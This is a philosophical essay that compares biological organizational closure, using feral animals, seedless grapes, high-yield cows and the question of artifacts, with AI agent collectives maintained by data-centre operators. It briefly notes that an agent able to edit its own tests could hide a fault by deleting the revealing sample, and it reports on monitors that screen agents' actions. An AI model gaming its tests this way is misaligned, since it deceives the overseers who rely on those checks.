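Without human care, a maize plant and a silkworm would fare very differently over the next week, although both lineages would probably end. A lone pig of a hardy breed could live in the woods for years and leave no descendants. Feral populations are therefore direct evidence about lineages and only indirect evidence about individuals.

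Escaped farm animals are even weaker evidence about closure. Suppose a pig escapes through a broken fence. Its heart and liver maintain each other in the woods just as they did in the pen, so the escape hasn't added a link between them. Whether the pig then thrives or starves shows how much it depended on the farmer.

A thriving feral pig is independent of its former keepers, though it isn't strictly self-sufficient, since no organism is. Many free-roaming dogs still depend partly on people, because they live on food that people throw away.

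Biologists can also agree about how a feral animal lives but disagree about whether to call it wild. Some domestic Japanese quail went feral in Hawaii, and one author argued that after many generations they could be treated as wild quail. *Going Wild in the City*, a later review, rejects this, partly because domestication probably reduced the birds' genetic variety. The choice of label does not affect what organs each quail has or how they work.

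### Seedless grapes and high-yielding cows

People wanted many of the traits that make organisms dependent, and these traits can affect the body in very different ways. The sultana grape became seedless through a natural mutation, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *The secret of seedless grapes*. Macquarie University explains that its flowers are still pollinated and fertilized, but the embryos abort and leave only tiny specks in the fruit.

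A seedless grapevine can't reproduce by seed, but its leaves still feed its roots and its roots still bring water to its leaves. It may not need people to reproduce, either. VitisGen3's *Seedlessness in grapes* notes that wild grapevines can grow roots where their stems touch the soil and produce a genetically identical plant. Growers use the same ability when they take cuttings.

High milk yields strain a cow's body. According to US Department of Agriculture figures, the average American dairy cow gave about 2,400 kilograms of milk a year in 1950 and gives about 11,000 now. The udder draws the sugar, fat, protein and calcium for milk from the cow's blood. In the first weeks after calving, many high-yielding cows can't eat enough to support their milk production, so they use their own body fat. Some develop milk fever, a dangerous fall in blood calcium, which vets treat by putting calcium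 back into the blood.

A cow in this state is still closed because her organs go on maintaining one another, but one of them takes materials the others need. Rich feed and veterinary care compensate for this. We can't tell how a trait affects closure just from knowing that breeders selected it for human use, since seedlessness barely changes the vine's body while selection for milk can put the whole cow at risk.

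### Are chickens like hammers?

An organism that people have shaped for their own use may be an artifact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard definition of an artifact as an object that someone intentionally makes for a purpose by modifying materials. The philosopher Helena Siipi adds that the maker must give the object functions that its raw materials lacked. Some domesticated organisms nearly meet these conditions, and *Living Organisms* describes "biotic artefacts" as a fair name for them.

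The anthropologist Dan Sperber holds that chickens are now as much artifacts as hammers and neckties, according to the review of *Creations of the Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. His *Seedless Grapes* (2007) argues that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artifactual functions at the same time.

Sperber's best example is the seedless grape. He argues that the fruit has kept its biological function, though it seems to exist only for our benefit. It still attracts animals that spread the vine. Those animals are now people, who enjoy the fruit and so grow new vines from cuttings instead of seeds.

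Propagation by cuttings fits the account of functions across generations surprisingly well. The vine produces fruit, the fruit leads people to take cuttings, and each cutting carries the vine's organization into a new plant. The same reasoning might give milk a second function, since it feeds the calf and also leads the farmer to feed the cow. But in both cases the effect depends partly on people whom the plant or animal doesn't directly maintain, so the argument supports a function in the lineage better than it supports an extra link inside the body.

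Sperber concludes that natural things shade into artifacts so gradually that "artifact" has no useful theoretical definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two identical garden paths, one laid deliberately and the other worn into the grass by someone walking to the vegetables every day. It is hard to see why only the first should be an artifact.

Preston (2022) objects in *The Artifact Problem* that a continuum alone doesn't make a category useless, since biology has plenty of useful categories with blurred edges. But she reaches a similar conclusion by comparing artifacts with species. Biologists use several species concepts for different purposes, which casts doubt on whether there is one category of species. She argues that there are also several defensible concepts of an artifact, which casts similar doubt on the general category.

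If either of them is right, calling a cow an artifact tells us rather little about her. The comparison with hammers also leaves out a difference that matters for closure. A hammer is useful even though its head and handle don't maintain each other, whereas a hen lays eggs only because her gut, liver, blood vessels and ovary keep one another working. People can use her for their own purposes because her body already maintains itself.

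*Artefact Kinds Need Not Be Kinds of Artefacts* argues that belonging to an artifact kind and being an artifact are independent. Breeders may have created the bulldog as a kind without making any particular bulldog in the way a carpenter makes a chair. Each puppy develops from a fertilized egg and builds its own organs. Even if the puppy did count as an artifact, we would still have to examine those organs before denying that it was organizationally closed.

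### What origin and purpose can change

Two seedless grapevines could have the same genes, structure and chemistry even if the mutation that made them seedless arose naturally in one and was introduced by a scientist in the other. In both, the leaves, roots and vessels would depend on one another in the same ways. If one vine is closed, the other is too, because closure is defined by what the parts do for each other, not by who or what first arranged them.

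Mossio's introduction to *Organization in Biology* contrasts the organization of living systems with artifacts. He describes a living system as having differentiated parts that it helps to maintain, which is true of a bred vine but not of a hammer. The contrast therefore works as a generalization about ordinary artifacts, but it doesn't make human design a reason to deny closure to something that maintains its parts.

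*Organism and Artifact?* discusses a more extreme possibility, organisms that synthetic biologists might one day design and build. It calls them "Paley organisms", presumably after William Paley, who argued that living things, like watches, must have a designer. Aetiological theories explain a part's function by its history, usually by the effects for which natural selection favoured it. A newly designed organism has no history of natural selection, so on these theories its heart would either have no biological function or get one only from the designer. The paper finds such theories inadequate and defends an organizational approach, on which the heart's function depends on what it now does in the body.

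This is a good argument against treating origin as decisive, but history is still relevant. An organism assembled a minute ago might have all the right links or might be about to fall apart, and we could not always tell which from a snapshot.

A system can likewise be closed and still serve an outside purpose, even when breeding has built that purpose into a cow's body, and perhaps when training has given an AI system its goals. However, having a goal from outside is not evidence of closure. The farmer's purpose and the cow's maintenance can diverge so far that, in milk fever, the cow may die because her udder is doing what breeders selected it to do.

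Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, gives a reason to hesitate before concluding that the udder violates a norm that belongs to the cow herself. Defenders of the organizational account say that a system's parts ought to behave in certain ways because otherwise the system would cease to exist. Corti replies that this fact about what would happen doesn't by itself establish what ought to happen. He suggests that the link between organization and norms might have to be stipulated instead.

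If he is right, we can't conclude from closure alone that the cow ought to survive or that her udder is at fault. We can still conclude that her organs maintain one another, since that is a claim about causes. A vet who treats her relies on that maintenance, because the infusion only restores calcium to her blood, and the rest of her recovery depends on her own body.

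## What operators do to keep an AI collective running

A vet can leave most of a sick cow's recovery to the cow's own body, but the operator of an AI collective can rely less on self-repair, because a failed memory chip doesn't heal. To find out whether the agents in a collective maintain one another, we first need to know what keeps them running, how often it fails and who repairs it.

### One request through a group of agents

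Suppose an accountant notices that her company's invoices show the wrong sales tax and asks three AI agents to fix the error. One divides up the work, the second searches the billing code for the fault, and the third tests the repair.

Each agent combines a language model with an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a model on its own as stateless, meaning that it turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing between calls. The program provides continuity by saving each response and building the next prompt from the agent's instructions, the work so far and any relevant notes.

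*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes how a call passes through one of Microsoft's systems. A gateway receives the prompt. A load balancer checks which endpoints (addresses where the model is available) are healthy and have room, then sends the prompt to one of them. There an inference engine runs the model on graphics processors (GPUs). The engine has already loaded the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A program called Kubernetes manages the underlying machines.

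The response may be a request to use a tool, such as a search of the company's code. The agent's program then presents a credential (a digital key), runs the search and adds the result to the next prompt. When the second agent finds the faulty line, it records this in a shared file, which the third agent reads before testing.

A job like this might take 200 calls to the model. If each call succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time and failed calls weren't retried, all 200 would succeed only about 82 per cent of the time. Agents' programs therefore usually retry failed calls, so the accountant never sees many of the small failures.

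### Hardware that wears out

Electricity is a supply, like food. Without it, processors stop at once and lose the contents of their working memory. Data centres typically have batteries that last a few minutes while generators start, and technicians test and replace both. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so processors slow down or switch themselves off within minutes if the cooling stops. The cooling equipment provides a standing condition, and its controllers provide regulation by speeding up pumps and fans as the load rises.

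*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) classifies 678 interruptions to a recurring training job that Meta ran on about 32,000 GPUs. Cooling caused only two. The count includes only failures that interrupted the job, and spare pumps and regular servicing help keep that number low, so it doesn't measure how much maintenance cooling needs.

Hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the interruptions. GPU memory was the largest single source, at 23 per cent, followed by devices on each server's internal connections, at 18 per cent. Storage drives caused 30 interruptions, many because a firmware fault stopped the drives from saving new data.

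We can compare clusters of different sizes by converting their failures to a daily rate per thousand GPUs. *Mycroft* (2025) cites the usual historical example, the Llama 3 training run of 2024, which was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives a figure for an older Meta model, OPT-175B, and *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports on a small cluster of newer B200 GPUs.

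| Training cluster | GPUs | Reported failures | Failures per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 2022 | 992 | More than 105 restarts, one every 14 hours | About 1.7 |
| Llama 3, 2024 | About 16,000 | 419 interruptions in 54 days | About 0.5 |
| B200 cluster, 2026 | 504 | 17 failures in 55 days | About 0.6 |
| Recurring Meta job, 2026 | About 32,000 | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | About 0.3 |

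The last rate assumes eight GPUs to a server, and the four sources define a failure slightly differently. Still, Meta's rate seems to have fallen a good deal. The company says faulty GPU calculations were the top cause of interruptions until engineers dealt with specific faults and began isolating bad GPUs aggressively. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar effort that cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. Failure rates therefore depend on the maintainers as well as the machines.

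Estimates for larger clusters are less certain. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, while *From Detection to Recovery* repeats an estimate of one every 30 minutes. The 18-minute figure means about 0.8 failures per thousand GPUs per day, nearly three times the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, so the larger number of GPUs can't alone explain the shorter time between failures.

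Estimates of how often network failures will interrupt a job depend heavily on the failure rate assumed for each link. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average, a 100,000-GPU job would probably fail within half an hour. The arithmetic is right, but the five-year figure is an assumption. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that 0.057 per cent of these links fail each month in Alibaba's data centres. At that rate, 100,000 links would produce a failure about every 13 hours.

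Some failures are hard to notice. *MCCL* describes "gray failures", in which a part keeps working but more slowly. Every other GPU has to wait for it, so one such part can delay training for thousands of steps. In silent data corruption, a processor produces a wrong answer and reports no error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) attributes six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent data corruption and cites Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two during Gemini's training.

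### Serving fails differently from training

Most of these figures come from training, where thousands of GPUs work in sync and one failure can stop them all. A running collective depends on serving, where many copies of a model answer separate requests. Training failures delay the next model, but they don't usually interrupt agents that use the current one.

Ranganathan and colleagues analysed all 156 high-severity incidents in Microsoft's model-serving system from April to June 2025. About 96 per cent of them affected a single endpoint. The inference engine caused about 60 per cent of the incidents, mostly because requests took too long or the machines ran out of resources. Infrastructure problems, including broken machines, caused about 20 per cent.

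Small mistakes in software can cause more incidents than broken hardware. Wrong or missing headers, the labels that tell the receiving software how to handle a request, caused about 20 of the incidents, while bad machines caused about six. These figures come from one company and leave out minor incidents, so other operators may see a different mix. But they suggest that replacing broken parts is only a modest part of keeping a served model available.

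### Records that go out of date

Unlike a memory chip, which wears out, software fails because something around it changes, because it reaches a state its programmers didn't foresee, or because it had a mistake in it from the start. For example, a program that doesn't release memory it has finished with can run well for days and then crash. Restarting it clears the memory, but the crash will recur until someone corrects the code.

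Using a model doesn't change its weights, but the drives that store them fail, so operators keep several copies, and software can usually replace a damaged one. The copy in a GPU's memory disappears whenever the machine restarts, and the engine must reload it, which takes minutes for a large model. The greater threat to a collective is that a company may withdraw its model, often a year or two after releasing it. Training a replacement is a form of manufacture and takes weeks or months.

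Many credentials expire on purpose so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Software renews those that last only an hour or so, but an administrator often has to reissue those that last months. Tools can also stop working when their suppliers change how other programs must call them. The agents rely on having working credentials and tools, which people maintain for them.

The agents' instructions are text, so they last as long as someone stores them, but they can suddenly become wrong. If the tax authority changes a rate, an agent that follows last year's instructions will change it back to the old one. An operator who rewrites instructions after seeing how the agents behave is regulating the collective.

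Shared memory goes out of date fastest because agents constantly add to it. A note that a test is failing becomes false as soon as another agent fixes the fault. The operator's storage system preserves the file, but the agents often correct its contents, so shared memory is a promising place to look for links between agents.

The agents are also temporary. When one crashes or finishes, the operator's software can start another in seconds from the same weights and instructions. This is the nearest thing to outside help with reproduction, but in Griesemer's terms it copies a form, because no material passes from the old agent to the new one.

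### Software, engineers and AI agents as repairers

Automatic recovery in training relies on checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model and the state of its training. When a GPU fails, the operator's software stops the job, brings in a spare, reconnects the machines, loads the last checkpoint and resumes training. Salpekar and colleagues found that this took up to ten minutes with about 100,000 GPUs. If a failure came every 18 minutes, a ten-minute recovery would leave eight minutes for training, or 44 per cent of the time.

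Their solution divides the GPUs into groups that each train a full copy of the model on different data. If one GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the others keep training and later bring it up to date. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised the share of time spent on useful work to 80 per cent.

Recovery of this kind often needs no human at the time, but the operator's software, not the agents, regulates the system. Foster points out that Kubernetes tools compare a system's actual state with the desired state and then apply known corrections, following a policy that a developer fixed in advance. The agents may be unaware of this, much as a patient may sleep while a ventilator adjusts its pressure.

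Engineers deal with the faults that such policies don't cover. At Meta, 37 of the interruptions came from numerical errors or silent data corruption, which investigators traced to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers out of the two trillion in a model had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers worked out which server had handled that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

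Physical repair can take longer still. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing repair by the supplier. The operator can move work to spare machines within minutes, but the spares will run out unless someone repairs or replaces the broken ones.

At Microsoft, automatic monitoring detected about 74 per cent of serving incidents before customers reported them. Engineers changed code or settings by hand in about 28 per cent of incidents and added capacity by hand in another 10 per cent. Restarting machines or rerouting requests, which was partly automatic, resolved about 13 per cent. In nearly half, staff watched and took no further action. A quarter of incidents took more than 32 hours to bring under control in April and more than 49 hours in May.

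AI tools helped Microsoft's engineers sort and diagnose incidents, but in most cases people still had to make the decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an AI agent doing more of this work. A routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

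Anthropic also reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in an API, an interface through which programs call each other, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. An engineer started the first job, and another oversaw the second. The two examples are good evidence that an AI agent can repair the systems around it. But Anthropic chose them, so they don't show how often Claude fails at such work, and they are weak evidence of how many repairs agents now make.

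### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed figures on AI's share of the work at an AI company also come from Anthropic. It says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into production in May 2026, measured by the lines it can attribute to Claude. The true share may be higher, because the company can't trace every line and some of the remaining code was generated automatically by other software.

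A newer figure comes from a filing that Anthropic made before selling shares to the public. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, while engineers spent more of their time directing and reviewing. This percentage may not be directly comparable with the earlier one, which counts lines rather than contributions. Neither measures how much the code matters, and a one-line correction that ends an outage can be worth more than a thousand lines of tests. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that Anthropic, in a study of its own workforce, also cautioned that more code is not necessarily better code.

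Code is only part of the work. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the second-highest level of six on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization. At this level, AI can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. At the top level, it would also find the problem, decide what to do and put the solution into use on its own. Anthropic says Claude hasn't reached the top level in any part of the work the company measured.

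Anthropic built the measure from internal records such as Slack messages, so it depends partly on what people wrote down. Research and development also includes designing experiments and preparing data, which are not maintenance, so the 26 per cent figure does not measure the share of maintenance that Claude leads. Claude presumably makes almost none of the physical repairs.

The same disclosures show how closely the operator regulates its agents. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviewed what agents had already done and passed about 50 cases a week to people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Much of the work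 therefore stops until someone replies, although agents may spend most of that time waiting for the answer to a simple question.

### Writing code is not yet maintenance

Agents that write code for their operator maintain their own collective only if the code produces or repairs something the collective needs. A later benefit isn't enough, just as a bricklayer who helps build a hospital isn't healing himself, even if its doctors treat him later. Code for a billing page therefore doesn't usually count as self-maintenance, though a repair to the load balancer that handles the agents' own calls might.

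Whether a repair counts as self-maintenance also depends on which agents benefit. "Claude" is the name of a family of models, and many separate groups of agents can use the same model. If one group repairs a server that only another group uses, it has helped to maintain the other group rather than itself, even if both use the same Claude model.

The nearest case to self-maintenance is Claude Code, the program in which Claude works as a coding agent. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude Code wrote about 90 per cent of its own code. But the agents that write a new version run in an older one, which usually works just as well afterwards, so they are helping to produce a successor rather than repairing the version they run in. Since the 1960s, programmers have similarly used compilers, which translate code into a form that machines can run, to build newer versions of the same compilers.

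Anthropic's filing describes a similar relation between models, in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. This resembles reproduction more than maintenance, because the older model's weights stay the same and the company may eventually withdraw that model.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that a language model doesn't produce itself and that its own activity doesn't even affect it directly. This is true of the weights while the model is in use, but less obviously true of a collective, because notes that one agent saves today can change what another does tomorrow.

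In the invoice example, suppose the second agent finds that the shared task file is unreadable and rebuilds it from a log. The third agent can't do its job without the file, so this is maintenance within the collective. It would still count if the accountant had to approve the change, because her approval doesn't rebuild the file. Claude's 800 fixes might also count if the errors had been interrupting the agents that made the fixes. The training jobs Claude rescued are a weaker example, because they probably served to build or test other models.

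The table lists the components and who maintains them. Times without a measurement above are rough values for a well-run data centre. The table omits replacement of a function because the agents never made their own electricity or repaired their own chips, so the operator didn't take this work over from them.

| Component | What goes wrong, and how soon | Who or what restores it, and how quickly | Form of outside maintenance |
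|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Processors stop at once without it | Batteries and generators take over within seconds, and technicians make repairs in hours or days | Supply |
| Cooling | Processors slow down or switch off within minutes | Controllers adjust it continuously, and technicians replace worn pumps and fans | Standing condition, regulation |
| Processors and storage | Single parts may last years, but a large cluster has several failures a day | Software switches to spares in minutes, and technicians or suppliers replace parts in days or weeks | Manufacture and repair |
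| Networks | Few links fail in any month, but one failure can stop a training job | Software reroutes traffic in seconds where a second path exists, and technicians replace parts | Manufacture and repair |
| Scheduling and serving software | Overloads develop in minutes, and updates can introduce faults at any time | Software restarts it in minutes, and engineers correct faults in hours or days, sometimes with AI agents | Regulation, repair |
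| Model weights | The loaded copy disappears on a restart, and the company may withdraw the model after a year or two | Software reloads a copy in minutes, and training a replacement takes weeks or months | Standing condition, manufacture |
| Tools and credentials | Credentials expire after hours or months, and tools can change without warning | Software renews some credentials, and administrators and suppliers do the rest | Standing condition, repair |
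| Instructions | They become out of date when the work changes | People rewrite them in minutes or hours, sometimes with agents' help | Standing condition, regulation |
| Shared memory | Entries can become false within minutes | Agents correct the contents, and the operator's software keeps the files | Storage and repair from outside, contents partly from the agents |
| Running agents | They crash, or finish after minutes or days | Software starts new ones in seconds | Reproduction, by copying |

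## Does anything in an operator-run AI collective remain closed?

Operators maintain nearly everything an AI collective runs on, so any organizationally closed part must be among the few things the agents maintain for one another. How much the agents maintain depends on how the operator divides the work, so one collective can have a closed part while another on the same hardware has none.

### Two collectives on the same servers

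Suppose a company runs two groups of three agents that check sales tax on invoices. Both groups use the same model on the same servers, and each works with four things:

- instructions, which describe how to check an invoice and how to write a good test
- tests, which are sample invoices with the correct answers
- a script, which fetches tax rates from a supplier
- shared memory, which holds the rates and notes about customers with exemptions

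All four are constraints on the agents' work. They shape what an agent produces during a job, and they are usually the same at the end of the job as at the start. The process they constrain is the agent's run, in which prompts become responses.

In the fixed collective, engineers maintain the instructions, the tests and the script, and set the rules for memory. Agents may add notes while they work, but the operator's software deletes them when the job ends. An agent that spots a fault in any of the files reports it to an engineer.

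In the repairing collective, engineers look after the servers and choose the model but leave the files to the agents. One Monday the supplier renames a column in its table of tax rates. The script can't find the old column, so it fills the memory with blanks and the tests fail. An agent rewrites the script until the tests pass, and the new script restores the rates. On Tuesday another agent finds a note about a new exemption and follows the instructions for writing tests to add a sample invoice that covers it. On Wednesday the third agent corrects an outdated paragraph in the instructions. It tries the draft on the sample invoices and saves it only when the answers are right.

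| Constraint | What maintains it in the fixed collective | What maintains it in the repairing collective |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Engineers | The tests, which decide whether a new draft replaces the old one |
| Tests | Engineers | The instructions and the memory, which guide an agent when it writes samples |
| Script | Engineers | The tests, which decide whether a rewrite is good enough |
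| Shared memory | The instructions, which guide agents when they write notes | The script, which refills it |

The table leaves out the agents because each run lasts only minutes. An agent's run resembles a chemical reaction, and the files resemble the enzymes that guide it. If anything in the collective is closed, it is the set of files, even though it is natural to say that the agents repair one another.

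### Setting the operator aside

After setting aside the engineers, servers and model, we remove the fixed collective's instructions, tests and script, because no member maintains them. We then remove the notes, because they depended on the instructions. Nothing closed remains, even if the agents check invoices extremely well and send one another hundreds of messages an hour.

In the repairing collective, all four constraints stay in the set. Each depends on at least one other and helps maintain at least one other, through five links in total. We can't split the set into two closed sets. The script and the memory, for example, would not be closed on their own, because the script depends on the tests.

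The links also seem to be direct. An agent has the instructions and notes in its prompt when it writes a new test, and nothing changes the test's wording afterwards. The tests act at the last step in repairing the instructions and the script, when an agent saves or discards a draft. Directness is easier to check here than in a cell, because the operator can log every call to the model.

So the repairing collective seems to contain a small subset that is closed by Montévil and Mossio's strict definition. Meeting that definition is a modest achievement, since two bad habits that sustain each other may also meet it, as Garson's example of panic disorder suggests.

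The subset is also fragile, because its closure depends on the tests. If engineers take over the tests, the instructions and the script lose their only support, and the memory then loses its support too. If they take over the instructions instead, the tests, script and memory still form a ring. If they take over the script or the memory, the instructions and the tests still maintain each other. Operators have a good reason to take over the tests, because an agent that can edit its own tests can hide a fault by deleting the sample that reveals it. This ordinary precaution could remove all the closure in the collective without making its agents any less capable.

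### The model's weights

The model is the hardest part to classify. Every repair in the repairing collective uses the model's weights, which the agents neither make nor maintain. The weights are a constraint rather than a supply like electricity, because use doesn't consume them. They act directly on the writing of every new script, test and instruction.

The definition allows a closed set to depend on an outside constraint, as the chemical network depends on its rock pore. But the pore only keeps the molecules together, whereas the model's weights supply most of what is needed to compose a repair. A virus is a closer comparison. Poliovirus has no ribosomes, so when it infects a cell, the cell's ribosomes use the viral RNA as a guide to build an enzyme, which then makes new copies of the RNA. Even if we don't count the ribosomes as part of the set, the RNA and the enzyme help to produce each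 other for as long as the infection lasts. The files in the repairing collective are in a similar position, with the operator's model in place of the ribosomes.

Few people would infer from this that a virus is an agent. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) hold that only cells show minimal agency. They argue that viruses only appear to show it, because they can't produce active behaviour without a host. This view is compatible with two parts of a virus maintaining each other inside the host.

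The comparison overstates the role of the files in one respect. A ribosome can't build the viral enzyme without the viral RNA, but a good model might write adequate tests without the instructions. If so, the tests don't depend on the instructions, and the table would list a link that doesn't exist.

Engineers could check this by deleting the instructions from a copy of the collective, asking the agents to write new tests, and comparing these with the tests that agents write when they have the instructions. They could do the same for the other links. They would also need to delete files in combination, because the instructions and the memory might contain the same fact, and the agents would still have it if only one were deleted.

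Better models would probably leave fewer real links. A model that can already write a good sample invoice gains little from a page of advice about it. But its training can't include the fact that one of this company's customers became exempt last Thursday. Links that carry such local facts are the most likely to survive. If an agent can restore a lost note from a sample invoice, and a lost sample from a note, then the notes and tests still maintain each other, however good the model is at general reasoning. The closed subset might therefore shrink to a pair of records, each of which agents use to correct the other.

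### A ventilated patient and five links

The repairing collective and a patient on a ventilator both depend completely on outsiders, and both may still contain something closed. But what remains when we disregard the outsiders is very different in each.

| | Alert patient with paralysed breathing muscles | Repairing collective |
|---|---|---|
| Main outside contributions | Movement of air, food and nursing | Power, hardware, storage, model and the software that starts agents |
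| What remains | Heart, liver, kidneys, marrow, blood vessels and the machinery inside their cells | Instructions, tests, script and memory |
| Links that remain | Far too many to list | Five at most |
| Directness | Many direct links, some uncertain | Apparently all direct |
| Do the parts that do most of the work remain? | Yes | No |
| Could replacing one part end closure? | Very unlikely | Yes, if engineers take over the tests |

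The number of links depends partly on how we describe the system. If an agent split the instructions into forty short files, the diagram would have many more links, but the collective would do no more to maintain itself. The kinds of work the remaining parts can do are more informative. The patient's cells contain the ribosomes and enzymes that turn food into new tissue, whereas the collective's files guide the rewriting but the operator's model and hardware carry it out.

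The collective would also have trouble lasting unless people occasionally corrected it. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that errors can build up once humans are no longer involved, and they imagine a cake mixture of eggshells, salt and flour that ends up in the fridge despite 98 per cent accuracy. If each repair had a 98 per cent chance of being right and nobody caught the mistakes, the collective would have about an even chance of making 35 repairs without an error. The tests would catch some errors, but an error in the tests could do more damage, because agents would then change good instructions to match bad samples.

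A person remains organizationally closed even while their immune system attacks healthy tissue. Similar mistakes by the repairing collective therefore don't show that it lacks closure, although they do suggest that its closure might not last long.

### Stopping, copying and restarting

If the operator of an AI collective halts every agent on Friday evening, each file will be identical on Monday morning, whereas a patient's organs can't stop maintaining one another for a weekend. This looks like strong evidence against precariousness. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) quotes a definition in which a process in a precarious network "will stop or run down" without the support of the others. Barandiaran and Almendros say that ChatGPT has no such precariousness, and that its hardware is unaffected even by whether any processing takes place.

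An operator's ability to halt a collective is not evidence that the collective lacks closure while it is running. Some living things can also stop. Embryos frozen for about thirty years have grown into healthy children, and bacterial spores and dry seeds can wait a long time before they resume growth. An embryo, like any cell, isn't closed while it is frozen, but nobody takes this as evidence that it lacks closure while it is growing.

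This reply is correct but incomplete. Freezing preserves an embryo because the cold stops decay as well as maintenance. If the embryo stayed warm and only its maintenance stopped, it would soon decay. A fair comparison would leave the collective's surroundings as they are and stop only the repairs.

Suppose engineers keep the agents running for a year but don't let them edit the files. The operator's storage system preserves the text, but the supplier renames its columns again and several tax rates change. The script now loads blanks, the memory is wrong, and the sample invoices have last year's answers. The script has lost a feature it needs to do its work, even though its text is unchanged. In this sense, the files decay unless the agents repair them.

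But unlike an enzyme, they don't eventually break down if nothing around them changes. A script can work indefinitely if its supplier doesn't change the table. Shared memory is a partial exception, because the agents' own work makes some notes false. The collective's precariousness therefore depends largely on how fast its surroundings change. In a month without changes, the script might need no repair, so an observer would see no sign that it depends on the tests. The case for closure would need evidence from a longer period that included several changes.

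A backup can replace the agents' repair work after accidental damage, but not after a change in the surroundings. If an agent accidentally deletes half the script, the operator can restore last night's copy. But if the script failed because the supplier renamed a column, last night's copy will fail too.

The operator can also start a hundred collectives from one saved copy, and their files will drift apart as their agents make different repairs. Copying neither adds nor removes a link in the original, but it makes its failure less serious. An operator can often undo a collective's failure in minutes, whereas nobody can restore a patient to her earlier condition after her liver fails. Barandiaran and Almendros require an agent to be at risk of degradation unless it acts in particular ways. The ability to restart from a copy greatly reduces that risk, so it counts more against agency than against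 closure.

### Which of the sceptics' objections survive

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model isn't an individual because people and their tools keep it in existence. If outside maintenance were their only objection, it would apply to the ventilated patient too. They discuss a similar case, describing someone in a nurse's care as "a patient in a hospital, not an agent". They mean that the nurse's actions aren't the patient's. They don't conclude that the patient isn't an individual, and they would be wrong to.

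Another part of their argument doesn't depend on who does the maintaining. They find it hard to say what the system is in a model. It could be the prompt as it passes through the calculations, the set of operations that transform it, or the hardware underneath. None of these produces itself or marks itself off from the rest. This objection applies equally to a model on its own and to the fixed collective. The repairing collective at least has a candidate, the four files, but they would be an odd individual because they exclude the agents people would naturally count as its members.

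They also consider the additions that turn a model into something like an agent, including memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and interaction with other agents, and grant that these can make a model less purely reactive. They compare a model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. But Leonard's body would maintain itself even if he lost every note, whereas in the repairing collective only the notes and other files maintain one another.

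Soto and Sonnenschein object that an AI system couldn't maintain itself, reproduce itself or make its own hardware. Closure can't require reproduction, since mules don't reproduce. The maintenance objection is too broad, because the repairing collective does maintain part of itself, though it can't maintain most of what it runs on. The hardware objection is the most serious. It doesn't rule out closure, but the collective's dependence on hardware it can't make explains why its closed subset is so small.

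They add that an organism's functions are inseparable from its materials, whereas software is independent of hardware. An operator could move the whole collective to another data centre overnight, and software would then have made every physical copy of its files. Even if this means that the agents maintain only a pattern and never a physical thing, messenger RNA has a similar role in the cell. It determines the order of a protein's parts, and the ribosome assembles them. If that is enough to make messenger RNA a constraint, we can't dismiss a file just because agents determine only its content. Unlike the collective, however, the cell also maintains the machinery that does the assembling.

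Mossio and Bich explain this difference with an idea from Stuart Kauffman. In an engine, the cylinder walls and the piston constrain a flow of energy so that it does work instead of spreading out as heat. An organism uses some of its work to rebuild the constraints that made the work possible, which an engine doesn't do. In a data centre, chips and wires direct the flow of electricity, and the agents use some of the resulting computation to rewrite files. There is a loop among the files, but none of the computation rebuilds the hardware that controls the energy.

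Their objection to calling the water cycle closed, that it would exist even if rivers didn't dig their beds, is harder to answer. If the agents in the repairing collective stopped mending their files, the operator's software would still start them every morning and the model would still answer their prompts. They would still check invoices, though badly. The repairs look like the river's digging, since they change how the activity goes but aren't needed for it to happen.

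In the invoice example, at most the files the agents maintain are closed. The script and the tests stop working without the agents' repairs. The collective's activity doesn't depend on those repairs, so the objection succeeds against the claim that the collective as a whole keeps itself going. The objection would be weaker if the agents also maintained something they couldn't run without, such as the program that gives them access to the model, but in this example they don't.

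### Goals from training and prompts

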